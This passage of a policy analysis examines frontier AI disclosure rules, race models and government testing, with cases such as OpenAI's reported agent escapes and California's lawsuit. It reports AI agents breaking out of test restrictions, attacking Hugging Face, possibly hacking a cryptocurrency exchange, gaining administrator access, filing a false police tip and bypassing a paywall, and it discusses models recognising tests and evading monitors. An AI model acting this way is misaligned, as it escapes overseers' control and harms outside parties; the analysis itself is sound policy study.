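The employees' warnings are the most direct evidence about priorities. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that executives told the two employees the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. Yang's (2026) Chinese summary of the story, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, adds that, according to the employees, the company brought in no extra controls afterwards. OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and had slowed some research, but accepted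 that it needed to improve faster.

OpenAI acknowledged much of the failure in its August report, which described several warning signs in the weeks before the attack that the company missed or did not act on (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*).

In September, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had dealt with several US government websites in unexpected ways, and Altman described an "extensive and ongoing review" of how agents had used the internet during training and testing, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites in New Model* (2026). By then the company had acknowledged dozens of incidents besides the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI reported the escape of September 20 within five days, identified the cause as a gap in its network restrictions, and stopped training its most advanced models while it fixed the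 problem. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the first incident OpenAI had reported that happened after July 20.

That report may have been incomplete. That same week, Transluce, an independent research group, said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not responded to questions about this when Kahn wrote.

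Outsiders played a large part in revealing these incidents because a break-in leaves traces on somebody else's computers. Hugging Face told OpenAI about the attack. An unreleased model's test scores and skipped tests leave no such traces. In the deterrence condition, p is therefore fairly high for an accident that reaches the outside world and much lower for capability or conduct, where it depends on employees and auditors. The incidents are weak evidence of how accurately companies report their models' strength, but they do show that for months OpenAI had important facts about its testing that no outsider could have checked.

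Yang notes that Google, Meta and Anthropic disclosed cases similar to OpenAI's. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in a private suit against those four companies and SpaceX, cites reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police and that another got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. OpenAI has disclosed more cases than the others, but the counts depend partly on how hard each company looked and what it chose to call an incident.

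### The state's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents were escaping. It also alleges that a swarm of agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, and that the company admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

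Part of the suit is about disclosure. Bonta says that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew of. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court. According to Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, the company said it has improved safety since the summer.

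The complaint's caption cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair-competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each misled customer as a separate violation, so misleading 400 customers could bring a $1 million penalty, the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The law also lets a court order a company to change its behaviour. Older, general laws may therefore do more to deter false assurances about AI than SB 53, which was written for that purpose.

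In this case, the state made a confidential admission public by putting it in a complaint. The public benefits from knowing the figure. But if what a company candidly tells officials is used in a lawsuit against it, other companies have a reason to say less or to count their incidents less carefully.

### A comparison with emissions tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the standard example of a product that passed its tests but broke the rules in normal use. Their software detected the official laboratory test from signs such as the pattern of speeds and the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on. The US Environmental Protection Agency found that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

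Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014 by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment on board. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical faults. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and the scandal cost the company more than $30 billion.

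Neither part of the deterrence condition held beforehand, since Volkswagen evidently thought it was unlikely to be caught, and the eventual cost did not stop it. The case supports having people outside the manufacturer's control test products in ordinary use. It also suggests that regulators can get the truth by refusing approval after questions have failed.

Much of the Volkswagen case does not carry over to AI. Regulators set a numerical limit for exhaust and a standard way to measure it, while AI developers largely choose their own tests and thresholds. The researchers could obtain a Volkswagen to test, but outsiders cannot obtain Alder's unreleased model. California, New York and Illinois do not approve AI models, so they cannot withhold approval as car regulators could. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating software, so investigators could find it and prove intent. A model might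 learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company wanting it to, and the company's report would then be misleading even though nobody had lied.

### Audits, whistleblowers and larger fines

Audits work by raising the chance of detection. If an auditor inspected the test records for a random third of Alder's releases and always noticed missing tests, that alone would provide the 33% chance of detection needed to deter the ten-week lie in the earlier example. The Illinois audit, which checks a company against its own framework, should catch a broken promise but not a weak test that the framework allows. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for outside evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

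Whistleblowers can reveal things no auditor thought to ask about, such as the executives' reply to the two employees at OpenAI. But SB 53's main protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who sees a colleague delete a test from the schedule might not qualify. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments narrowed the protection to this group.

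Even a covered employee may find the protection hard to use. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes three people who say OpenAI dismissed them in the autumn of 2026 for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. Outsiders can find both explanations plausible, because almost anything useful an employee could tell them about an unreleased model is also confidential. A wider law would protect every employee and contractor who reports to a regulator, and would state that confidentiality agreements do not forbid such reports.

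Penalties scaled to revenue, like the EU's, would fix the weakest part of the incentive to report, which is the size of the fine. But they have no effect where the law doesn't require a report, as with the Hugging Face attack, so the definition of an incident matters at least as much as the fine.

Heavy fines may also lead companies to test less, since test results could expose them to ruinous penalties, and the good-faith exception would often protect those that did. Legislators can reduce this risk by setting much lower penalties for breaches that companies report themselves. A company that discovers its own breach does best to report it if the reduced penalty is below p × F, the expected penalty for hiding it. With a 10% chance of detection, the reduced penalty would have to be below $60 million under a $600 million maximum, and below $100,000 under California's $1 million maximum. A company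 could easily spend $100,000 on lawyers before filing the report.

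## Public or restricted disclosure: the policy analyses compared

Even an accurate report can do good or harm depending on who reads it. Most policy analysts think developers should share their safety practices fairly widely, but share details that could help an attacker only with a small group. They agree much less about how widely developers should share information on capabilities.

### The case for publication

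In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broad AI safety bill and asked a group of scholars for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommends that developers publish much more about their models.

One of its main arguments is that journalists, academics, campaigners and ordinary users are often the first to notice that a technology is causing harm, partly because governments have few people to look. If only officials can read a report, people outside government can't use it to spot problems.

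Publication could also change how companies compete. If a company publishes its safety measures and someone checks them, everyone can see when it drops one. Bommasani and colleagues hope this leads to a "race to the top". Only reports on conduct can have this effect, since learning Alder's test scores gives Birch no new reason to be careful.

Outsiders may also help more with safety than with speed. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), notes that developers get plenty of objective feedback on whether an AI is capable but less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. Outside critics can correct this bias, but they usually need access to the model as well as a report about it. Many companies' terms of service forbid safety research, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking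 for legal protection for independent testers.

Publication also leaves less room for rumours like those behind the missile gap. Companies with powerful unreleased models invite similar guesswork.

Both public and restricted disclosure provide evidence that outside scrutiny works. The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI is based on published documents, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples that depended on private access. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI also let British and American government testers try unpublished versions of their safeguards, then used the flaws the testers found to strengthen those safeguards.

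### Transparency that changes nothing

Some scholars object that disclosure rules encourage "transparency washing", in which companies publish a great deal but nothing else changes. Bommasani and colleagues take this objection seriously, and their history of the tobacco industry shows how it can happen.

By the 1950s there was strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. The cigarette companies' own research confirmed the harm, but in public they stressed uncertainty. When the United States first required a warning on packets in 1966, the companies lobbied to keep it to a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Every packet then carried a disclosure, but smokers still did not have the companies' evidence. Much of it came out through lawsuits, which the largest companies settled in 1998 for at least $200 billion over the next 25 years.

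Bommasani and colleagues conclude that an independent party has to verify what companies publish. To avoid empty transparency, they recommend clear standards, reports that the public can read, and a plan for using the information in later decisions. The plan is the hardest of these to supply. SB 53 requires companies to publish, but it sets no consequence for a company that truthfully reports a high risk and has followed its own framework.

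### The case for restriction

The most familiar reason to restrict disclosure is to protect trade secrets. Bommasani and colleagues answer that companies lose little by publishing what their competitors already know. This is a good answer for released models, but it does not cover Alder's unreleased model, which matters in the race because Birch does not know about it. For commercially sensitive facts, Bommasani and colleagues accept reports to the government alone, as long as the government can keep them secure.

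Published details can also help people misuse a model. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations. A general account of how Alder trains its models to behave well is unlikely to help an attacker, but a precise account of the monitors on its internal agents could show an attacker or a misaligned model how to avoid them.

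Foreign rivals can read anything a company publishes. According to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), one aim of Trump's June 2026 order on AI is to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. The risk of helping rivals is a strong argument against publishing training methods but a weak one against publishing a testing schedule, which would not help anyone build a model.

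The objection to publication from race models is that competitors may speed up when they learn that they are close. Charnock and colleagues give a current example. If a company publicly disclosed that it had moved a large share of its computing power from customers to internal research, its competitors might feel they had to do the same. Bommasani and colleagues argue for publication and discuss possible risks to privacy, security, trade secrets, free speech and innovation, but they do not address the race objection.

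Companies may also be more candid in private, because a company that has to publish the flaws it finds in its own governance has a reason not to look hard for them. Charnock and colleagues add that a company can use a competitor's published weaknesses to excuse its own, much as OpenAI's rule on rivals' safeguards allows.

### Openness about what?

Bostrom's paper is useful here because it treats openness as several separate choices.

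Bostrom worries most about openness in science and source code. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. This makes it harder for the leader to pause. Suppose Alder leads Birch by eight weeks and has six months of essential safety work that it can do only after building its model. If it pauses to do that work, it will finish about eighteen weeks behind Birch. In a close race, a leader could also lose its lead by using any safety method that slows its AI down.

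Bostrom considers openness about safety methods "unambiguously good" unless it reveals too much about other things. He also generally welcomes openness about goals and governance. If rivals expect to share in the benefits whoever wins, they have less reason to give up safety for speed. In race-model terms, this kind of openness lowers enmity.

Bostrom finds that openness about capabilities has mixed effects. It helps governments and the public prepare, and shows officials when they may need to step in. But it may also intensify the race, a concern for which Bostrom cites the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues. That model supports the concern only under some conditions, so the citation makes the case against capability disclosure look stronger than it is.

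Early research spreads anyway, so a developer could publish at first and stop when the most dangerous period begins. But Bostrom notes that nobody can rely on a promise to share the benefits of AI if the developer can withdraw it just before those benefits arrive. A disclosure law is a more credible commitment than a company policy because it is harder to withdraw, but it is also harder to suspend if publication turns out to be dangerous.

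### Designs in between

Most recent proposals give different readers different amounts of detail. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), an early and detailed proposal, divides the information into three categories. Details of development, including current and planned training runs, go only to government. Information about risks and safety measures also goes to other developers and independent experts. A developer receives these reports only if it contributes its own, so companies have a reason to join.

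This protects trade secrets fairly well. An incident report, for example, would describe the dangerous behaviour but not the model's design, data or training. It protects much less well against racing, because "risks" includes evidence of dangerous capabilities. In the paper's biology example, only government receives an evaluation of a model's skill in biological science, but rivals also receive the results of tests on whether the model could help make a dangerous pathogen. Birch could learn a lot about Alder's position from those results.

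Kolt and colleagues suggest removing companies' names from some of the reports that go to developers and experts, but admit that readers may still work out which company wrote them. If Alder and Birch were the only participants, Birch would know that any report it had not written was Alder's, while with five participants it would know only that the report came from one of the other four.

To keep companies from dropping out, Kolt and colleagues propose that each pay a deposit on joining and get it back in stages as it reports in good faith. They also suggest protecting companies from some of the legal liability their reports might create. In aviation, NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, so pilots do not have to confess directly to their regulator.

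Charnock and colleagues adapt the tiered approach to internal use. Developers would publish a general account of their internal models, and give regulators or independent assessors the sensitive details. They would report whenever their use of these models changed significantly, and at least every 90 days.

The authors pick out four disclosures that they think would bring large benefits at little risk:

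- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond
- how the internal models' capabilities differ, in broad terms, from those of its public ones
- which safeguards it applies to the internal models
- what share of the changes to its training process a human expert reviews

Three of these are about conduct, but the comparison with public models is about position in the race and may be riskier than the paper suggests. Birch can already test Alder's public models, so a broad account of how far ahead the internal ones are would let it estimate Alder's hidden lead. An unscheduled public report would also show that something had changed. A fixed schedule would avoid this.

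Charnock and colleagues recommend delaying the publication of some facts. A developer could tell auditors at once how its internal models relate to its public ones, and publish this a little later. A delay protects a new technique while it is most valuable, but it doesn't hide a lead very well. If Alder publishes its January scores in June, Birch can compare them with its own January scores and see that it was eight weeks behind. Birch will probably assume that the gap is still similar.

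Companies can also report a broad capability band, such as OpenAI's "High" or "Critical" level, instead of a score. Bands usually hide small differences, but not when a company crosses from one band to the next. If Alder announces on March 1 that it has reached a new band, and Birch reaches it on April 26, both know the gap is eight weeks. If companies reported their bands only on fixed dates, they would know the gap less precisely.

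An independent assessor can keep nearly everything confidential and publish only a conclusion. Bostrom suggests a trusted neutral party that would monitor progress at several organisations, help them coordinate at critical moments and perhaps settle disputes. METR's review of internal models at four companies is a step toward this, though METR has no power to coordinate them.

The table compares these designs.

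| Design | Who learns capability | Who learns safety practice | Who can check | Who is left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full publication | Everyone, including rivals | Everyone | Anyone, as far as public evidence allows | Nobody |
| Delayed publication | Auditors at once, everyone later | Auditors at once, everyone later | Auditors first | Anyone else who needs to act during the delay |
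| Capability bands | Everyone, roughly | Nobody, unless the company publishes it separately | Only people who can see the scores | Researchers who need the full results |
| Public summary with confidential detail (Charnock and colleagues) | Everyone in outline; regulators and assessors in detail | The same | Regulators and assessors | Researchers without special access |
| Tiered reports (Kolt and colleagues) | Government; rivals and experts for dangerous capabilities | Government, participating rivals and experts | Government and experts | The public and developers that do not take part |
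| Independent assessor | The assessor | The assessor; everyone else gets its conclusion | The assessor | Everyone else, for the underlying evidence |

The reports that Kolt and colleagues propose are closed to the public, but participating rivals would learn more about each other from them than from a vague public summary. Disclosure can therefore be restricted in the legal sense and still move companies towards the public-information case in a race model.

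### What the race models cover

Most published race models that deal with disclosure compare full secrecy with full publication, and hardly any cover designs in between, such as summaries, bands or tiered access. The earlier work that Gan reviews deals with the value of arriving first, the number of competitors, hidden capabilities and the price of computing power, but not with these designs.

Delayed publication most closely resembles the deployment lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a longer lag makes pacing harder to sustain. But in that model, a company's new capability becomes visible at the same moment it starts to earn profits and create risk. A delayed report would reveal an AI model without releasing it, which could have a different effect. Fudenberg and Koh also find that a prompt yes-or-no signal about a rival's conduct can sustain pacing, which gives some support to using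 an independent assessor.

Claims that bands or summaries would calm a race are therefore extrapolation. The 2013 model's formulas can be extended to part of the question about bands, and the result is discouraging. Suppose two teams at maximum enmity have capabilities between 0 and 2, and each publishes only whether it is in the upper or lower half of that range. If both report the same half, each knows its rival is within the same one-point range. Because only differences in capability matter in this model, the teams are now playing the private-information game with a maximum capability of 1 instead of 2.

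When two teams report that their scores fall in the same half of the range, the risk of disaster averages 67%, compared with 42% if they had published nothing. Publishing exact scores would also give an average of 67%, because the band hides the size of the gap but still reveals that the race is close. The formulas do not apply when the teams report different halves, so this result does not settle whether bands are harmful overall. The analysis also leaves out rivals' ability to observe and respond to each other over time.

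An official who published only wide gaps in capability, which tend to calm rivals, would still reveal the narrow ones, because companies that understood the policy would take silence to mean that the gap was narrow.

### Is disclosure enough?

In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the time for relying on transparency was over. Anthropic had supported disclosure laws because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly which dangers would appear or how to test for them. Disclosure would provide the evidence for better laws, whereas detailed safety rules might have created a lot of pointless work. Amodei says Anthropic has seen this with its own voluntary policy, where a fixed list of requirements can lead to 95% of the effort going into things that matter very little.

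Amodei thinks this evidence now exists, mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability showed that AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. He wants governments to regulate the most advanced models the way they regulate aircraft. Independent testers would examine each model for dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed.

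Anthropic published a more detailed framework with the essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover wealthy companies that keep their best models to themselves, which the state laws can miss. Developers would still publish safety frameworks and six-monthly risk reports. They would also have to hire an independent evaluator, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop them from choosing the most lenient one.

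The proposal therefore keeps publication and adds a check and a consequence. The consequence matters most for a company that is honest but reckless. Under a disclosure law alone, Alder could publish an accurate report that its new model was dangerous and release the model the same day without breaking any disclosure rule. Customers and journalists could complain, but officials would need some other law to stop the release.

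Amodei himself gives some of the best arguments for staying with transparency. Regulators often know too little to make good decisions about a complicated industry, and the effects of a new technology are hard to predict until it is well established. A power to block models could also be abused for political reasons, so he wants to limit it to the four dangers and add protections against favouritism.

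Supporters of disclosure could add that it has not yet been properly tested. SB 53 has applied for less than a year, and legislators could raise its fines and widen its definition of an incident without giving anyone the power to block a model. Better reports would still not stop an honest but reckless company, so whether regulators should have that power depends largely on whether such a company is a greater danger than a mistaken or biased regulator.

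The Trump administration has taken a different position from both sides. According to EY, the administration's June order aims to reduce burdensome regulation and work with companies. The White House Accord that followed in September is voluntary and does not require companies to publish their audits, so it is an alternative to both binding rules and transparency. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

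Amodei's proposal also does not address part of the race. He describes a power to block a model's deployment or reverse its release, but unless the law also covered internal use, Alder could keep using a blocked model to build the next one.

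## Confidential reports to home governments: do they intensify racing between states?

A confidential report hides a developer's position from its commercial rivals but shows it to the home government, which may be racing another state. Suppose the developers Alder and Birch are based in rival countries. If Alder's government learns that Alder is eight weeks ahead, it may try to protect the lead by paying for more data centres or giving Alder's models to its armed forces. If it learns that the lead is shrinking, it may take over the project or press Alder to skip tests.

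*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recounts that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI that matches people at most mental work. A confidential report that confirmed a narrow lead would strengthen the case for such a program. But it could also help a government calm exaggerated fears or make sure its companies carry out their tests.

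### Applying the 2013 model to states

We apply Armstrong and colleagues' one-shot model to this worry, treating each country as one team; the application and calculations are our own. Before its developers report anything, a state doesn't know its own capability, which is the no-information case. Confidential reports show each state its own capability but not its rival's, which is the private-information case. In this model, moving from the first case to the second never makes the race safer. With two states, maximum enmity (e = 1) and a maximum capability of μ = 2, the risk of disaster rises from 0% to 33%.

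A state that finds its capability is 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and one that finds it is 1.8 chooses 0.9. When neither state knows its own capability, both take every precaution.

The 0% starting point is unrealistic because governments can learn something by trying released models, counting chips and talking to company executives. The table adds two cases in which states know something, using the same values for enmity and μ.

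| What the states know about their own strength | Risk of disaster |
| --- | --- |
| Neither knows anything | 0% |
| One knows its exact strength, the other nothing | 8% |
| Each knows only whether it is in the stronger or weaker half of the range | 24% |
| Each knows its exact strength | 33% |

If governments already have the rough idea in the third row, exact reports add 9 percentage points to the risk rather than 33, because the rough knowledge has already caused most of the increase. If only one state receives reports, the risk rises much less. The uninformed state cuts its safety slightly, from 1 to 0.93, because its rival will gamble if the rival turns out to be weak.

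The model also treats a company and its government as one player, and this assumption matters more. Alder already knows its own capability and decides how long to test. If its government does nothing with the report, Alder has no new reason to hurry.

If the government takes control instead, it may choose the safety level with different aims from the company's. If companies have an enmity of 0.5, because second place is still profitable, while their governments see a rival state's victory as equal to disaster, the risk in the private-information case with μ = 2 is 19% when the companies choose and 33% when the governments do, even though each side knows as much as before. The effect reverses if governments mind losing less than the companies do, which here means an enmity below 0.5. The danger the model predicts therefore depends heavily on what officials want and whether they can act on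 it.

### Leaks, suspicion and exaggeration

Confidential reports may leak. If each state's reports leak to the other, the race becomes the public-information case, where the risk is 42% with these values. An office that holds reports from several developers is also a more valuable target for spies than any one company, because its files show which developer is ahead.

The United States is trying both to prevent such spying and to do more of its own, and rival governments can read its instructions for both. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, orders agencies to help willing AI companies with security, including staff vetting. It also makes collecting and analyzing threatening foreign AI technology a priority for the director of national intelligence.

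Even a report that stays secret can intensify racing if a rival assumes the worst about its contents. Birch's government, for example, may know that Alder shares its test results with intelligence officials but not know what those results are. Secrecy around US federal testing leaves room for such assumptions. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, found in August that many details of the new federal testing process remained confidential. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that it was still unclear which models the process covered, who had access to its rules, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

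The Chinese paper *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (Fudan University, 2026) treats the memorandum and the executive order on AI testing signed three days before it as parts of one change in American policy. This shows how an outsider can connect voluntary safety tests with a military programme, but it does not show that Chinese officials changed their plans because of that connection.

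Officials at home can misuse a report too. An alarming interpretation helps those who want a larger budget, as it helped the US Air Force during the supposed missile gap. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two states may judge the balance of power differently. In the worst case, both go to war expecting to win. Confidentiality makes exaggeration easier, because people outside government can't compare an official's claim with the test results.

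### What an informed government can do instead

A government with good information can correct such claims. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models with their developers, published an evaluation showing that models from China's DeepSeek lagged behind leading American ones. Officials who had expected China to be level or ahead could use that result to argue against cutting tests.

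A government can also impose the same limits on all its companies, which in Gan's model reduces risk much more than one company's restraint. But such a rule would not bind Birch, so Alder's government might refuse to adopt one.

Reports can also help in negotiations. Officials who know what their own companies' models can do can better propose a specific limit, estimate what they would give up by accepting it, and explain why both sides should fear going further. Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest that fear of a shared disaster can support restraint.

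These benefits depend on officials being able and willing to act. The executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives officials no power to block a release. In October, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The United States has much of the information it would need to set common limits or negotiate, but currently shows little interest in using it for either.

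### Testing agreements in the United States and Britain

CAISI, a Commerce Department office, was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Its agreements with developers are the closest thing the United States has to regular confidential reporting at the federal level. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including evaluations of unreleased models.

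Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the underlying models can do. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The stated aims include voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". Safety officials and people planning a race could therefore want the same test results.

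The clearest effects so far are on safety. Charnock and colleagues reported that companies had fixed weaknesses that government testers found in their safeguards. NIST gives no example of a test that led the government to fund, hurry or stop a developer. This is weak evidence against the worry that confidential reports intensify racing, because a decision based on a classified test could be classified too.

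British testing raises a slightly different problem, because the testing body also gave an intelligence service access to the model. British counterparts of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, have said they got access to Claude Mythos Preview through the country's AI Security Institute, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Britain does not have a developer near the front of the race, so this probably did little to intensify competition between states. The same arrangement in the United States or China would matter more.

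### The American response to Claude Mythos Preview

The response to Anthropic's Mythos model is the best-documented case of a government reacting to a dangerous new capability. Anthropic announced the model's hacking ability publicly, so the case shows what officials do once they know about a capability, but not how secrecy would change their response.

Some officials' first response to Mythos was to use it. In February 2026 the Pentagon moved to cut off Anthropic, which refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Axios reported that by April the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos anyway. Most organisations with access were searching their own systems for weaknesses, but it was unclear how the NSA was using the model. Other agencies were soon "clamoring for access", according to a second Axios *Scoop* (2026).

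The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to the model, which would have brought the total to roughly 120 organisations (The Next Web, *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). One concern was security. Another was that Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*. Anthropic replied that compute was "not a constraint" (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

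If computing power was the main concern, the objection may have protected existing users, including the NSA, more than the public. It also seems to have had little lasting effect, since the programme grew to 150 organisations, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

In May the Trump administration considered giving the government a formal role in checking new AI models. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to models but no power to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Mythos was probably not the only reason for this, since a source told Axios that a related security framework was in progress before that model came out (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026).

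Trump called off the signing of the order on May 21, hours before the ceremony. According to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026), he said he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead" over China. Some sources in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several chief executives could not attend, which may also explain the decision.

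The version Trump signed on June 2 was weaker. It gave the government 30 days of early access, down from 90 in the May draft, though some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Trump's stated reason fits the one-shot model poorly. In the private-information case, a strong state keeps more of its precautions than a weak one, but Trump treated the American lead as a reason to avoid a safety measure. The model can't represent a concern about losing that lead because it has no later rounds. The episode suggests that learning their country is ahead does not reliably calm leaders.

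The national security memorandum, issued three days after the order, pushes much harder for speed. Military and intelligence agencies must make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay". Officials must plan for more computing power and, where the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. The stated goal is a "decisive and enduring AI advantage". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

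Faster adoption need not speed up development, because an agency can start using an existing model sooner without anyone shortening the tests on the next one. The memorandum also requires agencies to test the AI they adopt and keep it controllable. But an agency that depends on having the newest model may object when its developer wants another ten weeks of tests. The memorandum gives agencies more reason to object, and the developer has reason to take the objection seriously because the memorandum threatens to end contracts.

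Releases became somewhat more cautious over the same weeks. On June 9, according to Paul Weiss, Anthropic released modified models with extra safeguards. Later that month, OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Knowledge of a dangerous capability therefore seems to have led to limits on outside access and to wider use inside the government. Neither the order nor the memorandum limits the training of more capable models. Neither mentions Mythos, so only the timing suggests that it contributed to the push for military adoption.

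### The October task force

By September the government also knew of dozens of incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond their tests. Its main response was the voluntary White House Accord, whose terms Basu summarised as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". In this case, bad news about safety led to promises of audits but no order to slow down.

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4, days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The Washington Examiner reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead the force.

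This choice could help or harm. The June memorandum also makes Clayton's office responsible for directing intelligence collection on foreign AI. A task force with access to both American test results and foreign intelligence could correct a false belief that China is about to take the lead. But the memorandum also orders the intelligence agencies, among other users, to adopt AI faster, so Clayton has reasons to want new models quickly. The task force is too new for its record to support either account.

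### China's arrangements with its developers

Chinese companies also report to their government, but the best-known rules mostly concern products for the public. Since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Much of the testing is for forbidden political content. The rules don't cover models that a company doesn't offer to the public, so registration gives officials little information about the strongest internal models.

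China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, which gives the Chinese government another way to ask about unreleased AI models. Outsiders don't know whether officials have used the law for this purpose, and that uncertainty could increase American suspicion in the same way that secret American testing increases Chinese suspicion.

China's response to DeepSeek is a useful case, although it followed a public release rather than a confidential report. DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, and the next month Xi Jinping included the company's founder in a meeting with leading entrepreneurs. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, and that technical problems with those chips delayed its next model. The state evidently wanted a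 stronger national industry, but its intervention slowed the country's most famous AI developer.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If this is right, American officials who take their own companies' reports as proof of a close race could provoke the race they fear.

### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

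The public record mixes military plans, commercial pressure and safety concerns, so it can't show how much any confidential report changed decisions. A better test would compare decisions before and after the date officials received a result.

| What to examine | Reports intensify racing if | Reports support restraint if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official estimates of foreign AI | They become more alarming than the evidence justifies | They move closer to the evidence |
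| Money and computing power | Officials cite a test result when giving a developer more of either to go faster | Officials cite it when paying for defences or safety work |
| Length of safety tests | Developers shorten them after the government learns that a lead is small | The government makes all its developers keep to a minimum |
| The rival state's plans | They change after news of secret testing | They change only after public releases, or not at all |

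Researchers would need to compare these cases with cases involving similar models that officials had not tested. If the Pentagon adopted both kinds equally fast, the test reports would probably not be the cause. Much of this evidence will be classified, and historians may have to wait decades for it. A congressional committee or an inspector general with the right clearances could check the dates and reasons much sooner.

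### Keeping safety reports away from military users

The June order already lists some safeguards. When a company gives the government access to a model, the terms are meant to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, and limits on use and disclosure. The limits on use could matter most, because if officials may use test results only to assess danger, a military buyer can't search them for the most powerful model. The White House had not published the final framework by September, so outsiders can't tell how strict these limits are.

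Separation would go further by giving the tests to an agency that neither buys nor uses the models. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in a similar way in 1974, giving the safety of civilian reactors to a new regulator and the weapons and research programmes to a different agency.

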